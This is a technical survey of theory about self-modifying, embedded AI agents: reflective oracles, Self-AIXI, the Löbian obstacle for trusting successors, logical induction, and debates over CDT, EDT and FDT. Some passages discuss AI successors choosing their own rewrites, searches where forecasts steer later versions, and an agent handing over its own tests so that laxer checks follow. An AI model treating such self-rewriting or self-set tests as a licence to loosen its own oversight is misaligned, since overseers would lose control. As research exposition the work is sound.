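A program can ask an oracle whether it returns 1 more than half the time, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer is wrong, because always answering yes makes the program always return 0, and always answering no makes it always return 1. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x. The only consistent value is x = 0.5, where the program returns 1 exactly half the time and the oracle is therefore allowed to answer at random.

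| Program | p | Consistent probability that the oracle answers yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite of the answer | 0.5 | 50% |
| Does the opposite of the answer | 0.7 | 30% |
| Does what the answer implies | 0.5 | 0%, 50% or 100% |

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can follow the rules for all such programs at once. The last row shows that the rules do not always determine the oracle's answers. When a program conforms to predictions about it, several predictions are consistent, and the choice among them determines what the program does. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about a predictor that tells an agent its prediction. The predictor can control the agent by choosing which consistent prediction to announce, though the agent's pattern of responses determines which predictions are consistent.

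The oracle can also be used to build a CDT agent whose environment contains other agents like it. If the agent's two acts have expected utilities u₀ and u₁ on a scale from 0 to 1, it asks the oracle about a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above one half exactly when the second act is better. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents reach a Nash equilibrium when they play a game, so no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Two copies in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma therefore defect, even though they can predict each other consistently.

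The construction by Fallenstein and colleagues avoids the five-and-ten problem by assuming that the agent is given a function that returns the result of each act, with a blank where the agent's own output belongs. An agent that had to derive this function from its own code would still need a theory of logical counterfactuals to determine what depends on its output.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that a program can approximate some reflective oracles with guesses that eventually settle, although it cannot compute how close its current guess is. They find it hard to justify assuming that all players in a game consult the same oracle. That assumption is easier to defend for an agent predicting itself, and perhaps for an agent and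 successors that inherit its methods.

### Self-AIXI

An agent that can predict its later choices might be able to plan less. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses its acts by working through all possible futures. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define a variant called Self-AIXI that replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. It has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about which policy it is following. At each step it does the following:

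1. For each possible act, it estimates the value of performing that act now and then behaving as it predicts it will.
2. It performs the act with the highest estimate.
3. It adds the act to its record and updates its beliefs about its own policy.

The agent estimates that each act it takes is at least as good as the one it had predicted it would take. As it observes these small improvements, it learns to predict further ones and begins to include them in its estimates.

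Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall against AIXI, calculated from the agent's beliefs about its environment, tends to zero. To prove the same for the true environment, they also assume that the agent comes to predict correctly what would happen if it followed AIXI's policy. They also tested practical approximations of the two agents, and the self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

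The proof depends on two assumptions about the agent. The first is that the policies Self-AIXI considers include the one it actually follows. This is not trivial to satisfy, because that policy is defined in terms of the agent's beliefs about all the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues left the construction of a set of policies that meets this condition to later work. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using a reflective oracle. They show that the policies computable with the oracle include a version of Self-AIXI that uses beliefs about those same policies.

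The second assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", is that the agent's shortfall is not much greater after acts it would not normally take than after those it would. An invented example shows why this matters. An agent earns 3 if it keeps its present code, 10 if it makes two modifications in a row, and nothing if it stops after the first. It thinks there is only a 20% chance that it would make the second modification after the first, so the first seems to be worth 2 and the agent keeps its code. If it reached the second choice, it would see that the second modification was worth 10 and make it, but it never gets there, so it never discovers that its forecast was wrong.

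An agent that planned two steps ahead would make both modifications. A one-step planner might also do so if it treated the first modification as evidence about itself. If making the first raised its estimated probability of making the second from 20% to 40%, the first would be worth 4, which is more than 3. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one of the published formulas for Self-AIXI omits this update, probably by mistake, and would make the agent a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. They also report that nobody has shown the off-policy condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments, so the convergence proof is still incomplete.

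### One model of the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing from its own actions about other agents that reason as it does. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way to combine the two sets of beliefs. The paper's "joint AIXI" uses a single universal predictor for the full sequence of actions and observations, then plans with its predictions.

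The trouble comes from the agent's own acts, which may follow no pattern that the predictor can represent because optimal planning is harder to compute than any process it considers. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can make its predictions fail even in a simple world where each reward is 0 or 1 and equals the act just performed. For some sequences of acts, the predictor never becomes permanently confident that the reward will match the act. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this in worlds without chance events, but it is unknown whether it does so in worlds with them. The proof of failure also assumes that an adversary picks the acts, and joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself.

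A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle avoids the problem, because its actions are no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement, because it has unlimited computing power. The usual reason to build a successor is to get one that is faster or cleverer, and an agent that can already compute everything it needs has little use for that.

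*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the single-model approach further. Each hypothesis its agent considers describes a complete "universe", including the agent, its environment and any other agents. When the agent acts, it updates its beliefs about all of these together. If it thinks another program may share its base model, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too. It therefore cooperates with an exact copy in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. This is evidential decision theory (EDT) applied one act at a time, so it shares EDT's weaknesses, such as paying in Evidential Blackmail.

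An agent's predictions about itself and others converge to the truth if its prior beliefs meet two conditions. First, the agent must give a positive probability to every possible history, and so to every act of its own. This prevents the 0/0 problem, and it is the opposite of what Spohn and Levi recommended. Second, the agent must give a positive probability to the universe it is actually in, including its own way of reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues construct sets of universes that meet the second condition, using either reflective oracles or a new kind of predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can consult the predictor itself.

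They also adapt Self-AIXI's method to planning any fixed number of steps ahead. As the agent learns to predict the results of its planning, each new plan builds on forecasts that already reflect its earlier planning, so a short search can achieve what would otherwise take a longer one. Under further assumptions, the agent's policy converges to one that plans with no limit on how far ahead it looks.

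These results concern the histories that actually occur. An agent that has correctly learned that it always keeps its code may still be badly wrong about what would happen if it changed that code, because it has never done so. Assigning the change a positive probability ensures that the agent has some estimate of the outcome, but the five-and-ten problem is about bad estimates for the option an agent rejects.

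### When the circle appears in a tree search

In a search with a known, finite budget, the agent can settle the last choice first and work backwards, so its forecasts of its own choices are not circular. Without a last step, a bad forecast can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a branch of the tree is worth 10 if every later version maintains it, but if some version abandons it, only 1, less 0.01 for each round of maintenance before it was abandoned. A version that expects the next one to abandon the branch should abandon it now and save 0.01. Every version can reason this way, and looking ten rounds ahead makes no difference if each expects the branch to be abandoned in the eleventh. With a known last round, the last version would maintain the branch because one more round secures the 10. Each earlier version could predict this and would maintain it too.

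The lack of a deadline does not always cause this trouble. If rewards are bounded and the agent discounts later ones by a fixed factor, a policy is optimal when no single change could improve it in any situation. This is why one-step improvement can be enough for agents like Self-AIXI, provided they value every situation correctly, including those they never reach.

The circularity also returns when descendants can alter the search rule, because clade metaproductivity depends on that rule. Suppose that a child's clade would yield 0.60 under the present rule and its rival's clade 0.58, but the child would change the rule and so lower its own clade's yield to 0.55. The search should choose the child only if it predicts that the rule will stay in place. To evaluate the child, it therefore has to predict how the child will evaluate others, including children that may change the rule again. If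 a descendant can make modifications use less of the budget, or can extend the budget, the search may also no longer have a known last step. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) avoid this because their agents cannot edit the search rule.

Forecasts are also harder to get right when descendants can read them. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. A correct forecast is still possible if the reaction is milder. Suppose a child tries less hard when it expects to succeed, so that a forecast of q gives it a success rate of 1 − q/2. The search can then announce two-thirds and be right. But if the child succeeds exactly when the forecast is below one half, no number is right. A reflective oracle could still answer a question about a child that consulted it and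 did the opposite, but only by answering at random and never revealing an exact number that the child could contradict.

Some searches are more exposed to this than others. HGM's node agents never see clade scores, so they cannot react to them, but the Self-Improving Coding Agent's modifying agents can read the whole history of the search. Suppose that history contained forecasts of what later versions would do, and those versions tended to do what they read. Many different forecasts would then come true if written, so whoever wrote the forecasts would be choosing how the later versions behave.

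## Whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does

A parent that wants a cleverer successor can't check in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, it would already be as clever as the successor and would have little reason to build it. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, call this the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. People who write a chess program that beats them can't predict its next move, but they expect it to win because they know how it chooses its moves. A parent likewise has to approve its successor's way of reasoning without knowing what the successor will conclude.

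Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would rather leave the other alone when given the chance to modify it. The definition depends on which modifications are possible, and it also covers designers deciding whether to leave a program as it is. A theorem of logic makes it hard for agents that rely on proof to trust even a successor with the same goal and standards of proof, which ought to be the easiest kind to trust.

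### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that act only on proof. Let T be an agent's theory, meaning the axioms and rules it uses in proofs, and let G be its goal, such as "the reactor never overheats". The agent takes an action b only if T proves "if I do b, then G". Suppose it considers building a successor with the same theory, goal and rule for acting.

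1. The parent may build the successor only if T proves "if I build it, then G".
2. The parent doesn't know what the successor will do. It does know that the successor will perform an act b only if T proves "if b, then G".
3. To conclude that the act is safe, the parent must also prove that if T proves "if b, then G", then "if b, then G" is true.
4. It needs step 3 for every act that the successor might perform.

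T can't prove step 3 in general, even though anyone who relies on T presumably thinks that what T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves s, then s" only when T already proves s. The parent can therefore rely on the successor's proofs only for acts that the parent can prove safe itself, and by the Vingean principle it can't have checked them all. If T could prove step 3 for every sentence, it would prove "1 = 2", and every act would count as safe.

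Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory containing arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose a theory T containing arithmetic proves "if T proves s, then s". Adding "not s" to T as an axiom gives an enlarged theory that proves T doesn't prove s. This amounts to proving that the enlarged theory is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of s in T. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves s.

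### Weaker and weaker successors

The parent can get past step 3 if its own theory is stronger than its successor's. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. A parent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. That successor can't approve another proof-based agent like itself, so the chain of successors ends with it. A root that starts with T₁₀₀ can have at most 100 further generations along any branch.

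This limit matters very little for a search with a known budget. If b modifications remain, no branch can grow by more than b generations, so it is enough for the root to use T_b. The theories also agree about almost everything that matters in practice. The limit is more serious for a program that is meant to improve indefinitely. People who accept arithmetic often come to accept, on reflection, that it is consistent, which adds to what they can prove. In a descending line, each generation gives up some conclusions of this sort, and no later version can recover them, because an agent can't prove the correctness of a theory stronger than its own.

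The designers could instead give every agent standing permission to build others with the same theory and rule. If they believe T is correct, they can see from outside that this is safe. But the permission covers only the kinds of successors they thought to describe. An agent that wants to divide its work among three smaller programs, for example, would still need a proof that doing so is safe.

### Goals that need less trust

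If a goal has the form "this never happens", the parent only has to prove that its successor's theory is consistent, not that the theory is right about everything. For example, if "the reactor never overheats" is false, the reactor overheats at some particular moment. In a world that runs by fixed, computable rules, that moment can be found by calculation. A theory that proved the false claim could also prove the result of that calculation, so it would be inconsistent.

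This makes an endless line of agents possible. Fallenstein found a sequence of theories in which each proves the next consistent. In one version, T_n consists of arithmetic plus the axiom "if no proof with a code number below n derives a contradiction from set theory, then T_(n+1) is consistent". (Each agent's successor now has a higher number.) T_n can prove the condition for its own n, because there are only finitely many proofs to examine. It can't prove that the condition holds for every n, so it can't rule out that the line stops somewhere. This is how the sequence avoids conflict with Gödel's theorem. The consistency of set theory is an odd basis for trust, though, because it has nothing to do with why the successor can run a reactor safely.

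Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss a partial solution called parametric polymorphism, in which parent and successor can use exactly the same theory. A simple version adds a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified whole number. An agent may perform an act if it can prove that nothing goes wrong for κ steps. A further axiom says that when κ is above 0, anything the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. The parent then reasons as follows:

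1. The successor will act only if the theory proves that nothing will go wrong for κ steps after it starts.
2. By the axiom, nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after it starts.
3. The parent can check the present step directly, which makes κ steps in all.

The axiom is correct when κ is 0 because there is nothing to prove, and if the whole theory is correct for one value of κ, it is correct for the next. A designer can therefore see that it is correct for every value, though the theory cannot prove this about itself. However, the designer must express the goal as something that holds trivially for zero steps and extends one step at a time. "Nothing goes wrong" fits this pattern, unlike "the job gets done eventually".

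### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, use a goal of the second kind to show what happens when agents trust their successors too much. In their example, an agent that accepts whatever its next version proves has to make sure that someone presses a button at least once, at any time. At each step, it waits if it can prove that the button will still get pressed, and otherwise it presses it.

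1. If the agent waits, its next version will either press the button or wait.
2. If the next version presses the button, the agent has achieved its goal.
3. If the next version waits, it will have proved that the button will still get pressed, and whatever it proves is true.
4. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent can wait.

Every version can use this argument, so every version waits and the button is never pressed.

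If all the versions use one theory that endorses its own proofs, the failure occurs because Löb's theorem makes that theory inconsistent. But consistent theories can fail in the same way. In an endless sequence where each theory proves that the next is correct about everything, not merely consistent, every theory must have at least one false theorem. Such a theory can prove that the button gets pressed and remain consistent, since no finite period of waiting refutes the claim. The mathematical structures that satisfy these theories contain steps that come after every ordinary whole number, and the button can be pressed at one of those steps.

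An agent that trusts its successors too little cannot approve even an obviously safe rewrite, while one that trusts them too much can put off an important task forever. A deadline prevents endless delay, because the last version before the deadline cannot wait. Valuing earlier completion more also helps. If the task is to press a button, and pressing it at step k is worth 0.9^k, each step of delay loses a tenth of the remaining value, so the agent presses at once. In both cases, events within a known number of steps determine nearly everything the agent cares about. If the goal is only that the button be pressed eventually, the outcome may still be worth everything or nothing after a million steps of waiting.

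### What this means for the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on without it. The new version normally keeps a proof searcher, so the value of switching to it depends partly on the rewrites it will later adopt. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the natural argument for trusting those later rewrites, that the new version will have proved them good, runs into the Löbian obstacle.

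Some rewrites may avoid this problem. If a rewrite speeds up the part of the program that earns rewards and does not affect the proof searcher, the same later rewrites should follow whether or not the machine switches. The machine might then be able to compare the two options without judging those later rewrites. Replacing the proof searcher with a faster one is harder to justify, because the new searcher would find the same rewrites sooner, which helps only if they are good.

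Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem doesn't resolve this difficulty, because it assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove from those axioms. An outsider who believes the axioms may therefore know that all the machine's future rewrites will be improvements, while the machine has no proof of this.

### Trusting later probabilities

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need a proof that its successor is right. As Demski and colleagues recount, Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But he didn't show that agents that reason this way would trust their successors.

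Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, proved that one can assign consistent probabilities to sentences that include sentences about those very probabilities. If P is the assignment, it satisfies this condition for every sentence s:

- if a < P(s) < b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(s) < b"

P thus assigns the right values to claims about itself to any finite precision, but not exactly. Take the sentence L, "the probability of L is below one half". If P(L) were below one half, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is L itself, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above one half, P would assign probability 1 to that, and so probability 0 to L. P(L) is therefore exactly one half. P assigns probability 1 to "P(L) is between 0.49 and 0.51", but only one half to "P(L) is below one half". No ordinary program can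 compute P. Even perfect self-knowledge isn't enough for trust, since an agent can know exactly what it will believe and still doubt that it will be right.

Logical induction comes closer to trust. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it computes for longer. Its defining property is that no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount. One consequence is a form of self-trust, which says roughly that, for a later time m,

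- P_now(s | P_m(s) > p) is at least about p

The exact statement replaces "> p" with a slightly blurred threshold to avoid trouble with sentences like L. An inductor's current probabilities also come to match the average of the probabilities it expects to assign later. Suppose it now assigns 0.3 to a claim and expects to assign either 0.9 or 0.2 after more computation. It should give the higher figure a probability of one in seven, because 0.9 × 1/7 + 0.2 × 6/7 = 0.3. The inductor also becomes confident that no proof up to a given computable length derives a contradiction from its axioms, even though it can't prove that the axioms are consistent.

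These guarantees hold only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantees also concern a single process's trust in itself as it continues to compute, while a parent that rewrites itself may hand over to a different process. According to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme, Demski now asks when one inductor should trust another. One inductor stands for human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other for progress in AI.

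### Recent theorems about trust

An agent can trust a successor's beliefs without trusting its choices. In addition to simpler results for updateless decision theory (UDT), Demski and colleagues prove a theorem about UDT 1.0 that doesn't just assume the agent's later decisions are good. The five-step proof considers an agent that can rewrite itself on Monday to force a particular act on Tuesday.

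1. Rewriting itself to force the act is worth the same as only pretending to, and then performing the act on Tuesday anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a Monday act that involves no rewriting and a Tuesday act.
3. The agent expects "whatever Tuesday act belongs to the best combination" to be worth at least as much as the best combination it can name now.
4. It is certain that this act is also the one that will look best when considered alone on Tuesday.
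5. It is certain that on Tuesday it will perform the act that looks best.

The agent can therefore do at least as well on Monday without rewriting as with the rewrite. It need not know what it will do on Tuesday, so the result seems to respect the Vingean principle. But step 3 is a demanding requirement. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and they admit that it almost violates the principle.

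A small doubt breaks the proof. Suppose the agent thinks that a particular act on Tuesday is worth 0.9, but sees a 10% chance that Tuesday's calculation will go wrong and produce something worthless. Leaving the choice open is then worth 0.81, so the agent would rather rewrite itself now to force the act. The unsigned draft *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that such an error does not grow through the rest of the proof. If step 3 is off by at most 0.09, the agent values rewriting itself at most 0.09 more than leaving the choice open. Errors in steps 4 and 5 add to the total in the same way. The draft's claim that such errors vanish on average applies to an agent that faces the decision repeatedly.

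Showing that an agent's average error goes to zero gives rather weak protection against irreversible mistakes. Suppose the agent badly misjudges a rewrite in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on. After a million rounds, it has made only seven such mistakes, and its average error is tiny. But any of the seven could have replaced it with a program that never learns again. Demski and colleagues raise a related problem. A learning agent can't find out how good a permanent change is, because it never finishes seeing the consequences. Their theorem therefore allows a rewrite to change only one later response, which can't itself be another rewrite. They expect future theorems can relax this limit but not remove it.

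The draft's main theorem also assumes that the agent's present act is no evidence about its later one. The draft gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise, which looks like this with a parent and a successor:

| | Successor does X | Successor does Y |
|---|---|---|
| Parent does A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Parent does B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better by 0.1 whatever the successor does. But if the parent expects the successor to do Y after A and X after B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it chooses B. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the successor in the predictor's role. A parent and successor that run nearly the same code are especially likely to face it. The draft offers two ways to drop the assumption. The agent can settle for a weaker kind of optimality, or it can commit itself to exploring its options, which is dangerous when the options are successors.

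Combining UDT with logical induction raises another problem, because UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, which are a logical inductor's worst. Demski and colleagues use counterfactual mugging with a biased coin to illustrate how they would like such an agent to behave. The agent first sees some practice tosses. On the real toss, it is asked to pay $10 if the coin lands heads, and it receives $100 on tails if the predictor expects that it would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after those particular practice tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay only if its probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

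An agent like this would defer to its better-informed later self unless a predictor gave it a reason not to. It isn't yet clear how to get the same behaviour when the new information comes from longer thought instead of observation, because it is hard to say what counts as an observation in that case. Another line of work would let instances of a UDT agent communicate. Scott Garrabrant suggested this as a way to improve the tiling theorems after Demski gave a talk on them (Demski, 2025, *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*).

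### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine avoid the Löbian obstacle because they do not require proofs. Löb's theorem restricts only what a theory can prove, so good test results can still make a claim probable. But a test result supports only claims about cases like those tested. A successor that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests. If it fails 0.1% of the time, it has a 90% chance of passing them all, and it would fail about ten times in its next 10,000 tasks.

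Even these figures apply only if later tasks resemble the tests. The main reason to build a cleverer successor is to do things its parent can't, and the parent may not be able to check the results. Present systems largely avoid the question of trust because the outer search procedure never hands over control, so it doesn't need to rely on a node agent's judgement about later versions.

Proof can still be useful for something that stays fixed. Designers might prove that a container never lets the program inside it write to certain files. The proof would cover every later version of the program because it would depend only on the container's code. It would not show whether those versions made good decisions within their limits.

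An agent that judges successors by testing them faces the question of trust again if it can hand over the tests along with control. It would then have to judge its successor's tests, and the obvious way is with its own. This is circular but not contradictory, so no theorem rules it out. The risk is that a slightly lax test will approve a successor with a laxer one, which that successor will then use to choose the next version.

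## Whether a rational decision theory must recommend itself

Causal decision theorists accept that an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) will sometimes choose to replace CDT with another theory. Critics think this shows that CDT is the wrong theory of rational choice, but many of its defenders think it only shows that irrational agents sometimes do better. The debate, which began with human promises and threats, is about whether the best kind of agent to become is also one that acts rationally.

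### The case for the requirement

In *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A "straightforward maximiser" breaks an agreement whenever it would benefit from doing so. A "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements with those it expects to keep theirs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, constrained maximisers who recognise one another get 2 each by cooperating. A straightforward maximiser among them gets 1 when they recognise what it is and 3 when they don't, so it averages less than 2 if they recognise it more than half the time.

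Gauthier concluded that it can be rational to become a constrained maximiser, and that it is then rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would benefit the agent more at the time. Critics can accept the first conclusion but reject the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw both conclusions about a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and the agent values rescue at $1,000,000. Once in the city, an agent that follows CDT or evidential decision theory (EDT) sees nothing to gain by paying. If the driver is equally accurate about payers and non-payers, an agent that would pay expects $989,010 and one that wouldn't expects $10,000.

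In Parfit's hitchhiker, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to pay if they could do so while still in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if binding oneself to an act is rational, performing it without being bound should be too, since the driver responds only to whether the agent will pay. They add that people of every persuasion would be glad to hear that their daughter follows functional decision theory (FDT), because she would get more of what she wants, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. They don't consider a theory a good candidate for the theory of rational choice if, by its own standards, its followers should drop it as soon as possible, though it may deserve credit for revealing its own flaws.

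Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes the requirement more exact by comparing complete strategies, which specify an act for every decision problem. A decision rule is "self-recommending", given certain beliefs and values, if the strategies its followers carry out are among those the rule ranks highest. No rule should have to pass this test for every set of beliefs. For example, someone who has seen a coin land heads, but will soon forget it, would rather be a person who always bets on heads than one who weighs the evidence available at the time. The rule fails the test here because of the memory loss, so Meacham considers only agents that expect to learn from evidence in the normal way, keep their values and stick to their rule.

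EDT still fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, so the predictor almost never puts the million there. CDT also still fails, even in a case with no predictor. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on forever, all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she loses 10 units if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting one more makes her better off, so she accepts them all and ends with −9. If she had stopped after ten pieces, she would have had 0.999.

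### Rational irrationality

Parfit used a case from the economist Thomas Schelling to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man fears that the robber will kill them all anyway, because they could help the police find him. So the man swallows a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. He then says that he loves his children and so wants the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave. Parfit concludes in *Reasons and Persons* that taking the drug was rational, although the man's actions under its influence are not.

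Parfit uses the robbery case to argue against a principle close to Gauthier's: if it is rational to acquire a motive and would be irrational to lose it, then acting on it can't be irrational. While the robber is in the house, it is rational for the man to stay drugged, but that doesn't make it rational for him to ask the robber to kill his children.

David Lewis gave a similar answer to the taunt that two-boxers would be rich if they were so clever. When the two-boxers chose, there was no million to take, so they took the best option they had, which was $1,000. The predictor had reserved the million for people who would choose irrationally. James Joyce adds that a two-boxer can envy a one-boxer's situation without regretting her own choice, since taking one box would have left her with nothing.

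Meacham thinks the reply shows only that CDT is consistent, because it assumes that one-boxing is irrational. The reply does show, though, that counting winnings can't settle whether one-boxing is rational, since Lewis and his opponents agree that one-boxers end up richer.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) argues that the dispute conflates two things philosophers usually distinguish: a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing acts. Checkmate determines who wins at chess, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. MacAskill proposes "Global CDT", which judges acts, characters and rules separately by their expected effects. Under Global CDT, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. These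 verdicts are consistent because the first is about an act and the second is about a character.

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He agrees that it is reasonable to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to give it the best life. But he would build a CDT agent with different values. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. It will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks almost never arises in a world like ours.

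This is a plausible account of how evolution deals with threats, but it is less useful to someone building a program for a purpose. An owner who wants a trading program to make money would have to give it a second goal, which the program would pursue at the owner's expense whenever the two goals conflicted.

### From the best agent to the right act

A decision theory isn't correct just because it is profitable to have and recommends itself. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which selects whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor rewards only agents that follow this theory, it is the best one to have, but its choices are still irrational. It can even recommend itself, since an agent that follows it and has to choose between "keep" and "replace" will keep it.

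Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor in this example rewards a theory, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards an act. The distinction also helps them answer Parfit's robbery case. The man's refusal to open the safe protects him, and his ravings are a side effect of the drug. If he could refuse calmly and make the robber believe it, he would be just as safe and less likely to hurt anyone. The case shows that a useful disposition doesn't justify everything it leads to, but one can still hold that the refusal itself is rational.

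The argument about the daughter is weaker, because an action can be good news about someone without giving them a reason to take it. In the smoking lesion problem, parents would be glad to hear that their daughter doesn't smoke, because it would be evidence that she lacks the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares still think she should smoke if she enjoys it. MacAskill makes this point when he says he would hope his child followed EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer.

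He also describes a case, Bomb, in which an act can no longer do any good. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to go right, and would have left the box empty if she had expected it to go left. She made a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from its choice.

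Under FDT, the agent takes the left-hand box. Judged in advance, going left carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death and going right costs $100, so going left is better unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶. But the agent can see the bomb, so it knows exactly what each option will bring. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent with this knowledge should take the best option, and FDT violates it.

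Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's essay that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that one should judge a policy by its expected value over everything that might have happened. MacAskill had objected that this standard would have someone order an avocado sandwich because she once expected to prefer avocado, even after finding out that she prefers hummus. Demski answered that the policy of ordering whichever she turns out to like is better, even by her earlier beliefs. This answers the sandwich objection but not the bomb case, where the best policy and the best act differ. Anyone who accepts Demski's standard has to think that outcomes the agent knows did not happen should still affect its choice.

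CDT's defenders have an awkward case too. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a traveller whom Death will meet tomorrow in whichever city he has predicted she will be in, and his predictions are perfect. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo for $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Someone offers her, for $1, a coin that even Death can't predict. If she lets the coin choose the city, she has an even chance of living. A CDT agent declines the coin because it treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, so it already acts as if it had at least an even chance without the coin.

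Lewis's explanation doesn't cover this loss, because the traveller could have bought the even chance herself. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) argues for FDT partly with its own counterexamples, including one in which the best act is causally dominated. Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong in the cases its critics cite.

### When rewriting is cheap

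A program may need only one edit to become the sort of agent who pays the driver, a change people can't easily make in themselves. This difference bears on a defence of CDT and EDT that Meacham attributes to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They blame Eve's loss on her inability to bind herself, and would not count a bad result against a theory if it only happens to agents who lack that ability. Meacham rejects this defence. The dispute hardly matters for a program that can always rewrite itself, because it can bind itself to stop after ten pieces of apple.

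Yudkowsky and Soares also object that commitments take foresight and use up resources. This objection also loses some force, because one general rewrite can prepare a CDT agent for every later predictor. Even a single Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor justifies the rewrite if it costs less than $999,000.

The rewrite must also change how the program decides on further rewrites. Suppose the program becomes a one-boxer but still chooses its edits by their causal effects. Once the predictor has filled the box, the program will change itself back into a two-boxer to gain another $1,000. A predictor that foresees this will leave the box empty.

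Binding doesn't help with predictions that are already complete when the agent starts to exist. Meacham considers a predictor who acts before the agent is born. A CDT agent that can bind itself still takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while an EDT agent gets the million. Son-of-CDT has the same trouble with predictors that read its ancestor, as in Retro Blackmail. The two sides therefore agree about some successors and not others:

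| | Causal decision theorist | Functional decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Successor to build if the predictor will read it | One-boxer | One-boxer |
| Is that successor's later choice of one box rational? | No | Yes |
| Successor to build if the predictor has already modelled the builder | Two-boxer | One-boxer |

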